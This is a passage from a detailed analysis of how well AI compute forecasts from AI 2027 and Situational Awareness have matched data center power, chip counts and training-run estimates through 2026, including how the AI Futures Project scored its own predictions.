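Total capacity can keep growing quickly even when many projects are late, because the ones that miss this year's deadline open next year. US data centers added 6.4 GW in 2024 and 8.5 GW in 2025, and Goldman Sachs expects 13.6 GW in 2026. Its article calls this the scheduled amount, but the figure must already include an allowance for delays, because it roughly equals the 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter plus the 11.5 GW that the analysts expect for the rest of the year after adjusting for risk.

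That forecast depends on construction speeding up after a slow first quarter. At that quarter's pace, the country would add only 8.8 GW in 2026, hardly more than in 2025.

### Is power the binding limit?

In March 2025, *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. CSIS argues that companies can buy chips faster than utilities can supply the sites, so the constraint is how soon a data center can get power. Gartner's Linglan Wang also thinks power now limits AI capacity, Tom's Hardware reports.

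Epoch AI disagreed in a December 2025 article, *Is Almost Everyone Wrong about America's AI Power Problem?* It argued that power costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can also afford to pay extra for electricity or build its own supply. Ostrovsky makes the same argument.

Gas plants cost far less than the data centers they would power. A data center with a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion to build and equip, by Epoch AI's usual estimate. With cooling and the IEA's largest allowance for spare generation, it would need about 2.2 GW of gas plants. At Aschenbrenner's $1 billion per gigawatt, those would cost $2.2 billion, or about 6% of the cost of the data center. Even if turbine prices tripled, the plants would cost less than a fifth as much as the data center.

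Waiting can cost more than that. By the same calculation, gas plants for a site the size of Colossus 1 would cost about $800 million, less than the $1.25 billion Anthropic reportedly pays in rent each month. The rent may also cover part of Colossus 2, but even half the rent would pay for the plants in under two months. A company in that position should be willing to pay several times the normal price for turbines to get them a year earlier.

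This argument works better for one company than for the whole industry. A company that pays double for a turbine moves ahead of other buyers, but total supply grows only when manufacturers expand their factories and utilities build more lines, and both take years. The IEA likewise thinks that shortages of equipment and chips have made the fastest growth scenarios less likely over the next few years, even though investment is booming. It thinks demand could exceed its projections after 2030, once suppliers have expanded.

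Electricity prices partly support each side. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, and that an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Some observers blame the regional grid operator's forecasts instead. Prices rose much less in Texas, where data center demand has also grown a lot.

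Texas also shows that suppliers can respond quickly when the market allows it. Its power plants all earn the price of the most expensive plant needed at that moment, so a shortage makes new plants profitable. Peak solar output there rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, according to Works in Progress. Companies built so much solar that the midday price of power fell from 93% of the price in the most expensive hour to 39%. Solar alone can't run a data center overnight, but Texas has other plants on the way, and Goldman Sachs expects the Texas market to tighten only slightly. Goldman sees much greater risks to reliability in the mid-Atlantic, the middle of the country and the Northwest.

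The existing grid may also have spare capacity, because utilities size it for a few hours of extreme demand a year. Ostrovsky writes that the grid could serve another 76 GW if data centers partly shut down during those hours, which would cut their annual consumption by only 0.25%. That would cover three-quarters of the 100 GW that US AI might need in 2030. He points out that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. But an owner should prefer a data center that pauses occasionally to one that opens two years late.

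So far, power shortages have delayed particular sites but haven't held the world's total below either forecast. The single-site power record that Epoch AI tracks has kept rising, and chip sales have kept up with Dean's forecast. But sales could continue for a while after power ran short, because customers might keep buying chips they couldn't yet plug in. The chips sold in 2025 need roughly 15 to 20 GW, while US data centers of every kind added only 8.5 GW that year. Chips sent abroad and older data centers converted to AI account for some of the difference, but some chips were probably waiting for a building or a power supply.

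Leaving power out of the model has therefore had little effect on the accuracy of Dean's forecast up to 2026. The omission matters more for 2027, when he expects AI's power needs to more than double again and Goldman Sachs thinks half of the scheduled US capacity could be late.

Power limits a single site more tightly than the industry as a whole. Situational Awareness predicts a 10 GW cluster for about 2028, but the largest US power plant has a capacity of only about 7 GW. EPRI and Epoch AI thought that training a leading model could take more than 4 GW by 2030, far less than Aschenbrenner's 100 GW. Ostrovsky puts it at 10 GW if trends continue, and expects companies to get around the limit on a single site by linking several data centers with fiber-optic cable, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

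## Estimates of the largest training runs

World chip sales and OpenAI's fleet have kept up with Dean's forecast, but the largest training runs seem to have fallen far behind it. The biggest run with a published estimate is Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI released the model in July 2025. In *AI 2027*, the leading company finishes a run eight times that size in February 2026. The leading developers rarely say how much compute they used to train a model, so this comparison relies on outsiders' estimates.

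### How to estimate a run from outside

If analysts know which chips a developer used and for how long, they can estimate a run's compute by multiplying the number of chips by peak speed, training time and utilization, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. GPT-4's 25,000 A100s were equivalent to about 7,500 H100s and would have done 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP at peak speed over three months. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies a utilization of a little over a third.

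Analysts can also estimate training compute by multiplying the model's parameter count by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. Parameters are the values that training adjusts, and each one requires about six operations per token, two to process the token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out the adjustment. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

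If the developer publishes none of these details, the training cost can help researchers estimate compute. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI concluded that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

As a last resort, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then uses that curve to estimate the compute of other models. When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by 4.6 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, the method gave 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) later estimated that pre-training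 GPT-4.5 cost around $200 million. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, that would buy about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about three times the benchmark-based estimate.

### Closed models and reinforcement learning

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models that were probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It rated nine of its estimates as high-precision, none of them for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It gave no number for eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

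Reasoning models such as o3 do a lot of extra computation while they answer, so a high score may be a poor guide to how much compute went into training. Algorithms also keep improving. A curve fitted to older models will therefore tend to overstate the training compute of a newer one.

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Outsiders can't estimate the compute used for this by counting tokens, because the model generates its own practice material and they don't know how much. Counting chips is also less reliable, because processors spend much of their time waiting for memory when a model generates text. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35% utilization for pre-training and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning. (Its appendix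 uses a still lower range, 1 to 10%.) In 100 days, 100,000 H100s would do 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilization and 9 × 10^25 at 10%.

The boundaries between training runs have also become harder to define. OpenAI probably made GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 by training one base model further in different ways, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). A developer may also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and analysts must then decide whether to count the large model's compute toward the smaller one's total.

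### The schedule and the published estimates

The table compares Dean's schedule with the largest run that had a published estimate.

| Date | Dean's prediction | Largest run with a published estimate | Share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok 3) | 46% |
| February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 13% |
| March 2027 | 2 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4, as of September 2026) | 3% so far |

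The twofold gap in May 2025 is small given how rough these estimates are, but the eightfold gap in February 2026 is much harder to attribute to estimation error.

The Grok 4 estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. Epoch AI puts the training cost at $490 million, based on a known number of H100-hours at about $2 each. That implies roughly 240 million H100-hours. To do 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, the chips would have needed to average nearly 60% of their peak 16-bit speed, whereas Dean assumes 20 to 40%. xAI may have used faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the run, or the FLOP figure may be somewhat inflated. Even at peak 16-bit speed throughout, the chips would have done less than 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

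The training runs in Dean's schedule grow about fivefold a year, the same rate that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives for frontier language models since 2020, so he wasn't predicting a sudden acceleration. At that rate, starting from Grok 4, the record would have reached 4 × 10^27 around the end of October 2026, eight months after his date. Aschenbrenner's slower rate fits Grok 4 better. Extended from GPT-4, it gives 5.7 × 10^26 for July 2025, but it gives 2.7 × 10^27 by November 2026, well above any published estimate.

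By September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) was asking whether anyone would train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, two years after Dean's date for this first step.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, though it reported "extremely wide uncertainty". It considered compute growth mostly on pace with its own forecast, with the largest training run as the one possible exception.

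### Models released in 2026

Nobody seems to have published the usual kind of training compute estimate for any frontier model of 2026. In September, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but the same page gave a months-old figure for the largest data center, so the training entry may also have been out of date. The newest entries in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which run to November 18, rank the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 but don't estimate how much compute either took to train.

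One independent commenter informally estimated that the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, were trained with about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The commenter assumed that a developer with 1 to 2 GW would use about 300 MW for three months, at 40% utilization. That is a guess about how much power the company could spare, not based on anything known about the model. The commenter also counted 8-bit operations, while Dean counts 16-bit ones. At 16 bits, the same chips would do about 6.5 × 10^26 operations, a little more than Grok 4's training compute.

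A second rough estimate is for a training run in Abilene. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March 2026 that the company was training a model there that he hoped would be the best in the world. The campus then had two buildings running, with a total of about 255,000 H100e. If OpenAI used both for three months at 40% utilization, the run came to about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of what Dean predicted for February. The run could have been larger if OpenAI trained for longer or also used other sites.

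A training run above 10^27 FLOP may have happened, but one of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would have needed a far larger share of a company's chips than either calculation assumes.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

Each new numbered GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that on that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. To finish in three months at 35% utilization, OpenAI would have needed about 370,000 H100 equivalents, nearly all the compute it had at the end of 2024. Instead, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

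Epoch AI attributes this to reinforcement learning methods, discovered around September 2024, that made post-training far more productive. Until then, developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training compute by a factor of ten and get the same performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of post-training does as well as $200 million did with the older recipe.

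That explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but the company could also have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training on that scale takes a large supply of suitable tasks and many experiments, which run more slowly on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and would have seen that as a disaster.

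Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and further increases would then add substantially to the run's total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but nobody outside the company can check the prediction without an estimate of the model's training compute.

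### When the hardware was ready

A site with a million H100e running at 40% utilization performs 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second. A training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would take about 116 days there.

That is optimistic for a modern model. In Dean's estimate for 2025, half of the training compute goes to post-training, for which he assumes 20% utilization, compared with 35% for pre-training. If half of the FLOP were done at each rate, the same site would need about 180 days.

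No single site could have met Dean's date. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated in December 2025 how much training compute the largest site could provide in a month. At that rate, the site would have needed about five weeks to match Grok 4 and around nine months to reach 4 × 10^27 FLOP. A run finishing in February 2026 would have had to start in mid-2025, when the largest site was even smaller. Dean's schedule therefore depended on developers spreading a run over several data centers.

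The hardware for a training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP now exists. Colossus 2 passed a million H100e in about June 2026, so a run that used the whole site at 40% utilization from mid-June could have reached that total by late September. At the same utilization, the site's present 1.5 million H100e would need about 77 days. Nothing indicates that SpaceXAI has done such a run, and it rents part of the site to other developers.

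### Where the compute went

Dean forecast that the leading company would have a total budget of 10^28 FLOP for 2025, and OpenAI had about as many chips as he expected. A run the size of Grok 4 would use only 5% of that budget. The rest of OpenAI's compute must have gone to uses other than training, or to training runs too small to set a record.

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training data generated by models), basic research and unreleased models. The table shows these amounts as shares of the $6.8 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, according to Epoch AI. The 2025 column uses Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research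 and serving users.

| Use of compute | Dean, 2024 | OpenAI, 2024 | Dean, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | About 7% (released models only) | 40% | Unknown |
| Experiments, synthetic data, other research | 25% | About 66% | 28% | Unknown |
| Serving users and monitoring | 35% | About 26% | 32% | About half |

The biggest difference is in the first row, where Dean's figure is 40% and Denain and Wu's is 7%. Part of the gap is a matter of definition, because Dean's figure may include attempts that OpenAI abandoned, which Denain and Wu count as research. Denain and Wu also measure spending, and chips usually do more useful arithmetic per dollar in a final run than in experiments, where jobs fail and wait for one another. Neither factor seems large enough to explain the gap.

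Other companies show a similar pattern. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final training runs took about 23% of those costs at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model.

For 2025, OpenAI's split can account for the whole shortfall. If final runs still took a tenth of research spending, and research took half of all compute, final runs got about 5% of the total, an eighth of Dean's 40%. An eighth of his 4 × 10^27 FLOP is 5 × 10^26, the size of Grok 4's training run. The exact match is a coincidence, since the tenth is a 2024 figure, but it suggests that Dean misjudged how companies would use their chips, not how many they would have. He had called the part of his supplement on chip use a best guess.

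A run on Dean's scale would also have been very expensive. At 40% utilization, 4 × 10^27 FLOP takes about 2.8 billion H100-hours, or $5.6 billion at $2 an hour. OpenAI's projected research computing budget for 2025 was about $9 billion, and spending more than half of it on one model would have left little for the experiments needed to work out how to train the next one.

Dean expected experiments to take a large share of compute only once AI systems were doing the research. But OpenAI apparently already devoted most of its compute to experiments in 2024, when human researchers supplied nearly all the ideas. Anthropic also spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training.

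Dean expected automated research to use 4% of compute in 2026. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that pace, this use would soon exceed a 4% share even if it started very small, although growth that fast can't last long.

### The Rubin objection

The later training runs in Dean's forecast depend on newer chips as well as more of them. He expected Nvidia's Rubin to be 2.4 times as fast as Blackwell and in wide use from 2027.

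In a 2025 discussion of the forecast, a commenter objected that Nvidia's Rubin chips would arrive too late for Dean's curve. Nvidia planned to release Rubin one and a half to two years after Blackwell, so training on it could start in late 2026 at the earliest, and more likely in 2027. Until then, the largest systems would use 1 to 2 GW of Blackwell chips, enough for at most 10^28 FLOP in late 2026. Reaching Dean's figure of 4 × 10^28 FLOP for late 2027 would take a 4 GW system of Rubin chips. The commenter doubted that anyone would build one so quickly, because companies had a reason to wait for Rubin Ultra, a much more powerful version due about a year after Rubin.

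Dean agreed with most of this. He replied that his chart already showed Rubin coming into use in early 2027, and that only an early version of Agent-2, with 10^28 FLOP, existed in late 2026. He hadn't known about Rubin Ultra when he wrote the forecast, but he thought that by then automated research would have made experiments so urgent that companies would no longer pace their purchases so carefully. That argument assumes AI research speeds up as it does in the scenario, so it isn't independent support for the hardware forecast.

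Nvidia began shipping Rubin in August 2026, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA’s AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*. If installation took about three months, the first systems could have started running around November, so both forecasts of the chip's timing look about right. The 4 GW system is much less likely. No site that Epoch AI tracks is due to reach even 3 GW before mid-2028, so a company would have to link several campuses to reach 4 GW.

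No single site can now reach Dean's next target, 2 × 10^28 FLOP by March 2027. At 40% utilization, a run that started in mid-June 2026 on every chip at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, and added the chips in each new building as it opened, would reach only about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of March. A company could still reach the target by linking several large sites, but only if it started months ago or can put several million H100e on the run now.

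## How the compute predictions have been scored

The AI Futures Project grades *AI 2027* by the speed of progress because, when something grows several times over each year, a small error in the growth rate soon becomes a large error in the amount. The project's pace multiplier is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted.

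The grade for OpenAI's valuation shows how the scoring works. According to the AI Futures Project, the valuation rose from $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 to $500 billion in October. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June. The actual rise took about six months, compared with two or three in the scenario, and Lifland later put the pace at 44% of the scenario's in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts.

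For steady exponential growth, dividing the logarithm of actual growth by the logarithm of predicted growth gives the same result. Dean expects the leading company's compute to grow 40-fold by December 2027. At 65% of that pace, it would grow 11-fold.

### A worked example

Dean put the world's stock of AI chips at 8.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 and predicted 18 million a year later. Epoch AI counts 20 million sold by then. Growth was therefore 1.14 times as fast as predicted, calculated as ln(20/8.5) divided by ln(18/8.5). At the predicted rate, reaching 20 million would have taken almost 14 months instead of 12.

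Other defensible choices lead to quite different results. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which would mean it started the year at about 6.7 million.

| Choice | Real growth in 2025 | Predicted growth | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's starting stock, chips sold | 2.35 times | 2.12 times | 1.14 |
| Epoch AI's starting stock, chips sold | 3 times | 2.12 times | 1.46 |
| Dean's starting stock plus his forecast production, with no chips retired | 2.35 times | 2.29 times | 1.03 |
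| Dean's starting stock, only chips running after a three-month installation | 1.88 times | 2.12 times | 0.84 |

The last row is the least fair comparison, because Dean forecast chips produced rather than chips running. The second row best describes how fast the stock grew, but it also counts growth that only made up for a lower starting point.

The choice of date matters most for quantities that grow in jumps, such as the compute at the largest site. Measured from Colossus 1's 100,000 H100e in September 2024, the pace against Aschenbrenner's growth rate was about 1.0 in May 2026. It rose to about 1.2 in June, when new capacity at Colossus 2 opened, which would have made his forecast look too cautious. By October it had fallen back to about 1.0 because no larger site had opened since.

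For the leading company, the uncertainty in the compute estimate matters more than the date. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. That gives a pace of about 1.1 against Dean's supplement, but the 90% range for the estimate gives paces from 0.8 to 1.3. Against the 2.5 million H100e in the *AI 2027* story, the central estimate gives a pace of 0.8.

### The AI Futures Project's grades

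In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded 15 quantitative predictions, seven of them about compute. It judged compute growth "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run. Its best-known result, however, is that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

That figure depends on how the authors averaged. They first combined the predictions within each category, then took the mean or median of the categories, which gave 58 to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions are about compute, but compute is only one of the categories, so averaging by category greatly reduces its weight. If those seven had averaged exactly 100%, the other eight would have averaged only 53%.

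The authors preferred the lower figure because they wanted to know when AI would automate its own development. They were more unsure how capable a given amount of compute would make an AI system than how much compute companies would have, and they could track capabilities directly.

Their method of turning a pace into a date shows why compute alone would be a poor guide. In *AI 2027*, AI systems take over coding about 1.75 years after April 2025. At 75% of the predicted pace, this would take 2.33 years, until mid-2027. At the pace of the world's chip stock, which is 1.14 times the predicted pace, it would have happened in October 2026, well before the authors now expect it. They are right to give compute less weight when forecasting AI capabilities, but the 65% does not mean that companies are building data centers at two-thirds of the predicted speed.

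The lowest grade, 17% for how much AI speeds up AI software research, also depended heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo explained at Second Thoughts that it was low mainly because the starting estimate had changed. The authors had decided that AI was helping less in early 2025 than they thought when they wrote the scenario, but they still measured progress from their original estimate. The growth since then was close to what they expected. Measuring the chip stock from its original starting estimate in the same way would give 1.14 instead of 1.46.

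In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its overall estimate to between 70 and 90%. The new estimate isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because the project had removed older predictions, including those about compute in late 2025. It also left out the compute budget of the largest Chinese company because it had too little data. It still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of world compute, though it didn't claim to know the share well.

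The project expects compute growth to slow from its present rate. In February, it moved its dates for the takeoff to superintelligence six months to a year later because it expected slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers.

### An early audit of *Situational Awareness*

In June 2025, an independent auditor checked Aschenbrenner's numbers against public data and found that they mostly matched. Aschenbrenner had given few figures for that year, so the auditor worked out where each trend should have been by mid-2025. The table covers compute and the money and electricity it requires. The auditor also examined algorithms and "unhobbling", but with much less certainty.

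| Indicator | Expected in 2025 | Evidence the auditor used | Verdict in June 2025 | Evidence since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Growth of half an OOM a year from GPT-4 | Epoch AI's estimates for individual models | Roughly on pace | Behind by November 2026, on published estimates |
| Largest training cluster | 300,000 H100e and 0.3 GW | Company statements about clusters of 100,000 or more H100s | Behind | About level, judged by the largest site |
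| AI investment | $300 billion | Four companies' spending plans, totaling about $320 billion | Slightly ahead | Probably further ahead in 2026 |
| Chips produced | 15–20 million | Wafer orders and analysts' reports, implying 12–16 million | On pace | About 13 million H100e sold |
| Share of TSMC's advanced wafers | Around 15% | Morgan Stanley's wafer estimate, implying 6–7% | On pace | No better figure |
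| Electricity | 3% of US production | Power contracts, implying 2.3–2.9% | On pace | About 2–4% |
| Leading company's AI revenue | $10 billion a year early in 2025, $20–40 billion by December | Microsoft's $13 billion and OpenAI's $10 billion | First step met, growth too slow | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |

The assessment of the largest cluster has changed most. The auditor judged it to be up to half an order of magnitude behind schedule and blamed networking, cooling and power. The auditor also thought that Colossus 1 still had 100,000 chips, but it probably had 200,000. Epoch AI later estimated that New Carlisle had the equivalent of 300,000 H100s that June, so the hardware at one site was on schedule. The auditor could still be right about the largest single job.

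The assessment of training runs has moved in the opposite direction, from ahead of Aschenbrenner's line to behind it. The auditor placed Grok 3 about 0.4 OOM above the line, partly because the line started from GPT-4's release in March 2023. Moving the start to August 2022, when GPT-4's training ended, cuts Grok 3's lead to about 0.1 OOM and lowers the pace from 1.4 to 1.1. The line has since risen well above any training run with a published estimate.

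Two of the favorable verdicts were weaker than they looked. The auditor counted the wafer prediction as met, although a share of 6 or 7% is less than half of what the auditor expected. The electricity figure mixed capacity in use with planned capacity, because it included contracts for power that companies would receive only between 2025 and 2027. Later estimates of actual consumption support the same verdict on electricity.

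### Later scorecards

Later reviewers have also judged Aschenbrenner's infrastructure forecasts favorably. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates his forecast of compute growth "on track" and calls rising investment his most clearly vindicated claim. It is less favorable on revenue, which was behind his forecast by any measure.

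These reviews don't add much independent evidence. The scorecard's verdict on compute growth comes from the June 2025 audit, which was already a year old. The scorecard's creator researched and drafted it with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude, and Jamie Harris had Claude do the main analysis for *How did Leo do?* (2026). Two reviews that use the same AI model and much the same public sources could easily contain the same mistakes.

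### Would the old trend have done better?

A forecast can score well simply because the trend was easy to extend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published in the same month as *AI 2027*, found that between 2019 and 2025 the performance of leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 each year and their power needs doubled annually. The table extends each scenario and this earlier trend from the same starting points.

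| Quantity | Start | Outcome | Scenario | Earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at the largest site, November 2026 | 100,000 H100e (September 2024) | 1.5 million | 1.3 million (Aschenbrenner) | 770,000 |
| IT power at the largest site, November 2026 | 237 MW (August 2024) | 1,246 MW | About 3,200 MW (Aschenbrenner) | About 1,100 MW |
| Leading company's compute, end of 2025 | 460,000 H100e (December 2024) | 1.74 million | 1.6 million (Dean) | 1.15 million |
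| World stock, end of 2025 | 8.5 million H100e (December 2024) | 20 million | 18 million (Dean) | 21 million |
| Largest known training run, February 2026 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (August 2022) | 5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^27 (Dean) | 5 × 10^26 |

Aschenbrenner's and Dean's forecasts were more accurate than the trend for the largest site and the leading company's fleet, where compute became more concentrated. Both correctly predicted that the leaders would grow faster than before. For the world's total stock of compute, Dean's forecast was barely distinguishable in accuracy from the trend, since both were within the count's margin of error.

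The trend was much more accurate than Dean's prediction on training runs. Its exact match with Grok 4 is partly luck, because the trend describes hardware rather than training compute, but Dean's prediction was off by a factor of eight, which is too much for luck to explain the difference.

The result for power depends on which data center the comparison starts from. If it starts from Colossus 1, at 139 MW, instead of Google's older site, at 237 MW, Aschenbrenner's growth rate gives about 1,800 MW and the earlier trend gives 650 MW, which makes his figure closer to the actual one. He also predicted a 1 GW cluster for 2026. Extending the earlier trend from the GPT-4 cluster's 10 MW would have given only about 0.2 GW by now.

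### How much the scores can prove

The AI Futures Project chose the averaging method that gave its predictions the lower score, and Kokotajlo thinks it graded them harshly, so grading its own work does not seem to have made it generous. The larger problem is that grading requires many small decisions that reasonable people could make differently. For example, *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project gives the best real score as 74.5%, from Anthropic's Opus 4.1, and calls progress "surprisingly slow". *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) credits the same model with 80% in August and calls the forecast remarkably close.

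The seven compute predictions also amount to fewer than seven separate tests. Dean's figures for the leading company's compute, power needs and training runs all depend on his figure for the world's stock of compute, so if that is wrong, they will be wrong too. Epoch AI supplies the site estimates and most of the chip counts and training estimates used to score the predictions, and Dean also took his growth rate for chip performance from Epoch AI. An error in its methods could therefore make a forecast look right or wrong on several measures at once.

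Epoch AI also revises its estimates, as it did for Prometheus, so any pace calculated from an estimate less than a year old may change.

The forecasts might also have helped to bring about what they predicted. Prominent technology investors backed Aschenbrenner's fund, including Patrick and John Collison of the payments company Stripe, according to Stock Alarm. But work at New Carlisle, Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta had begun before he published in June 2024, so his essays can't have prompted those projects. Buying a company's existing shares doesn't pay for its data centers either, though a higher share price can help the company raise money. The forecasts could more plausibly have influenced later decisions, such as the chip orders of 2025 and 2026 or Colossus 2, where work began eight months after the essays came out. But xAI, which is building Colossus 2, had already built one large site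 in Memphis and had its own reasons to want another.
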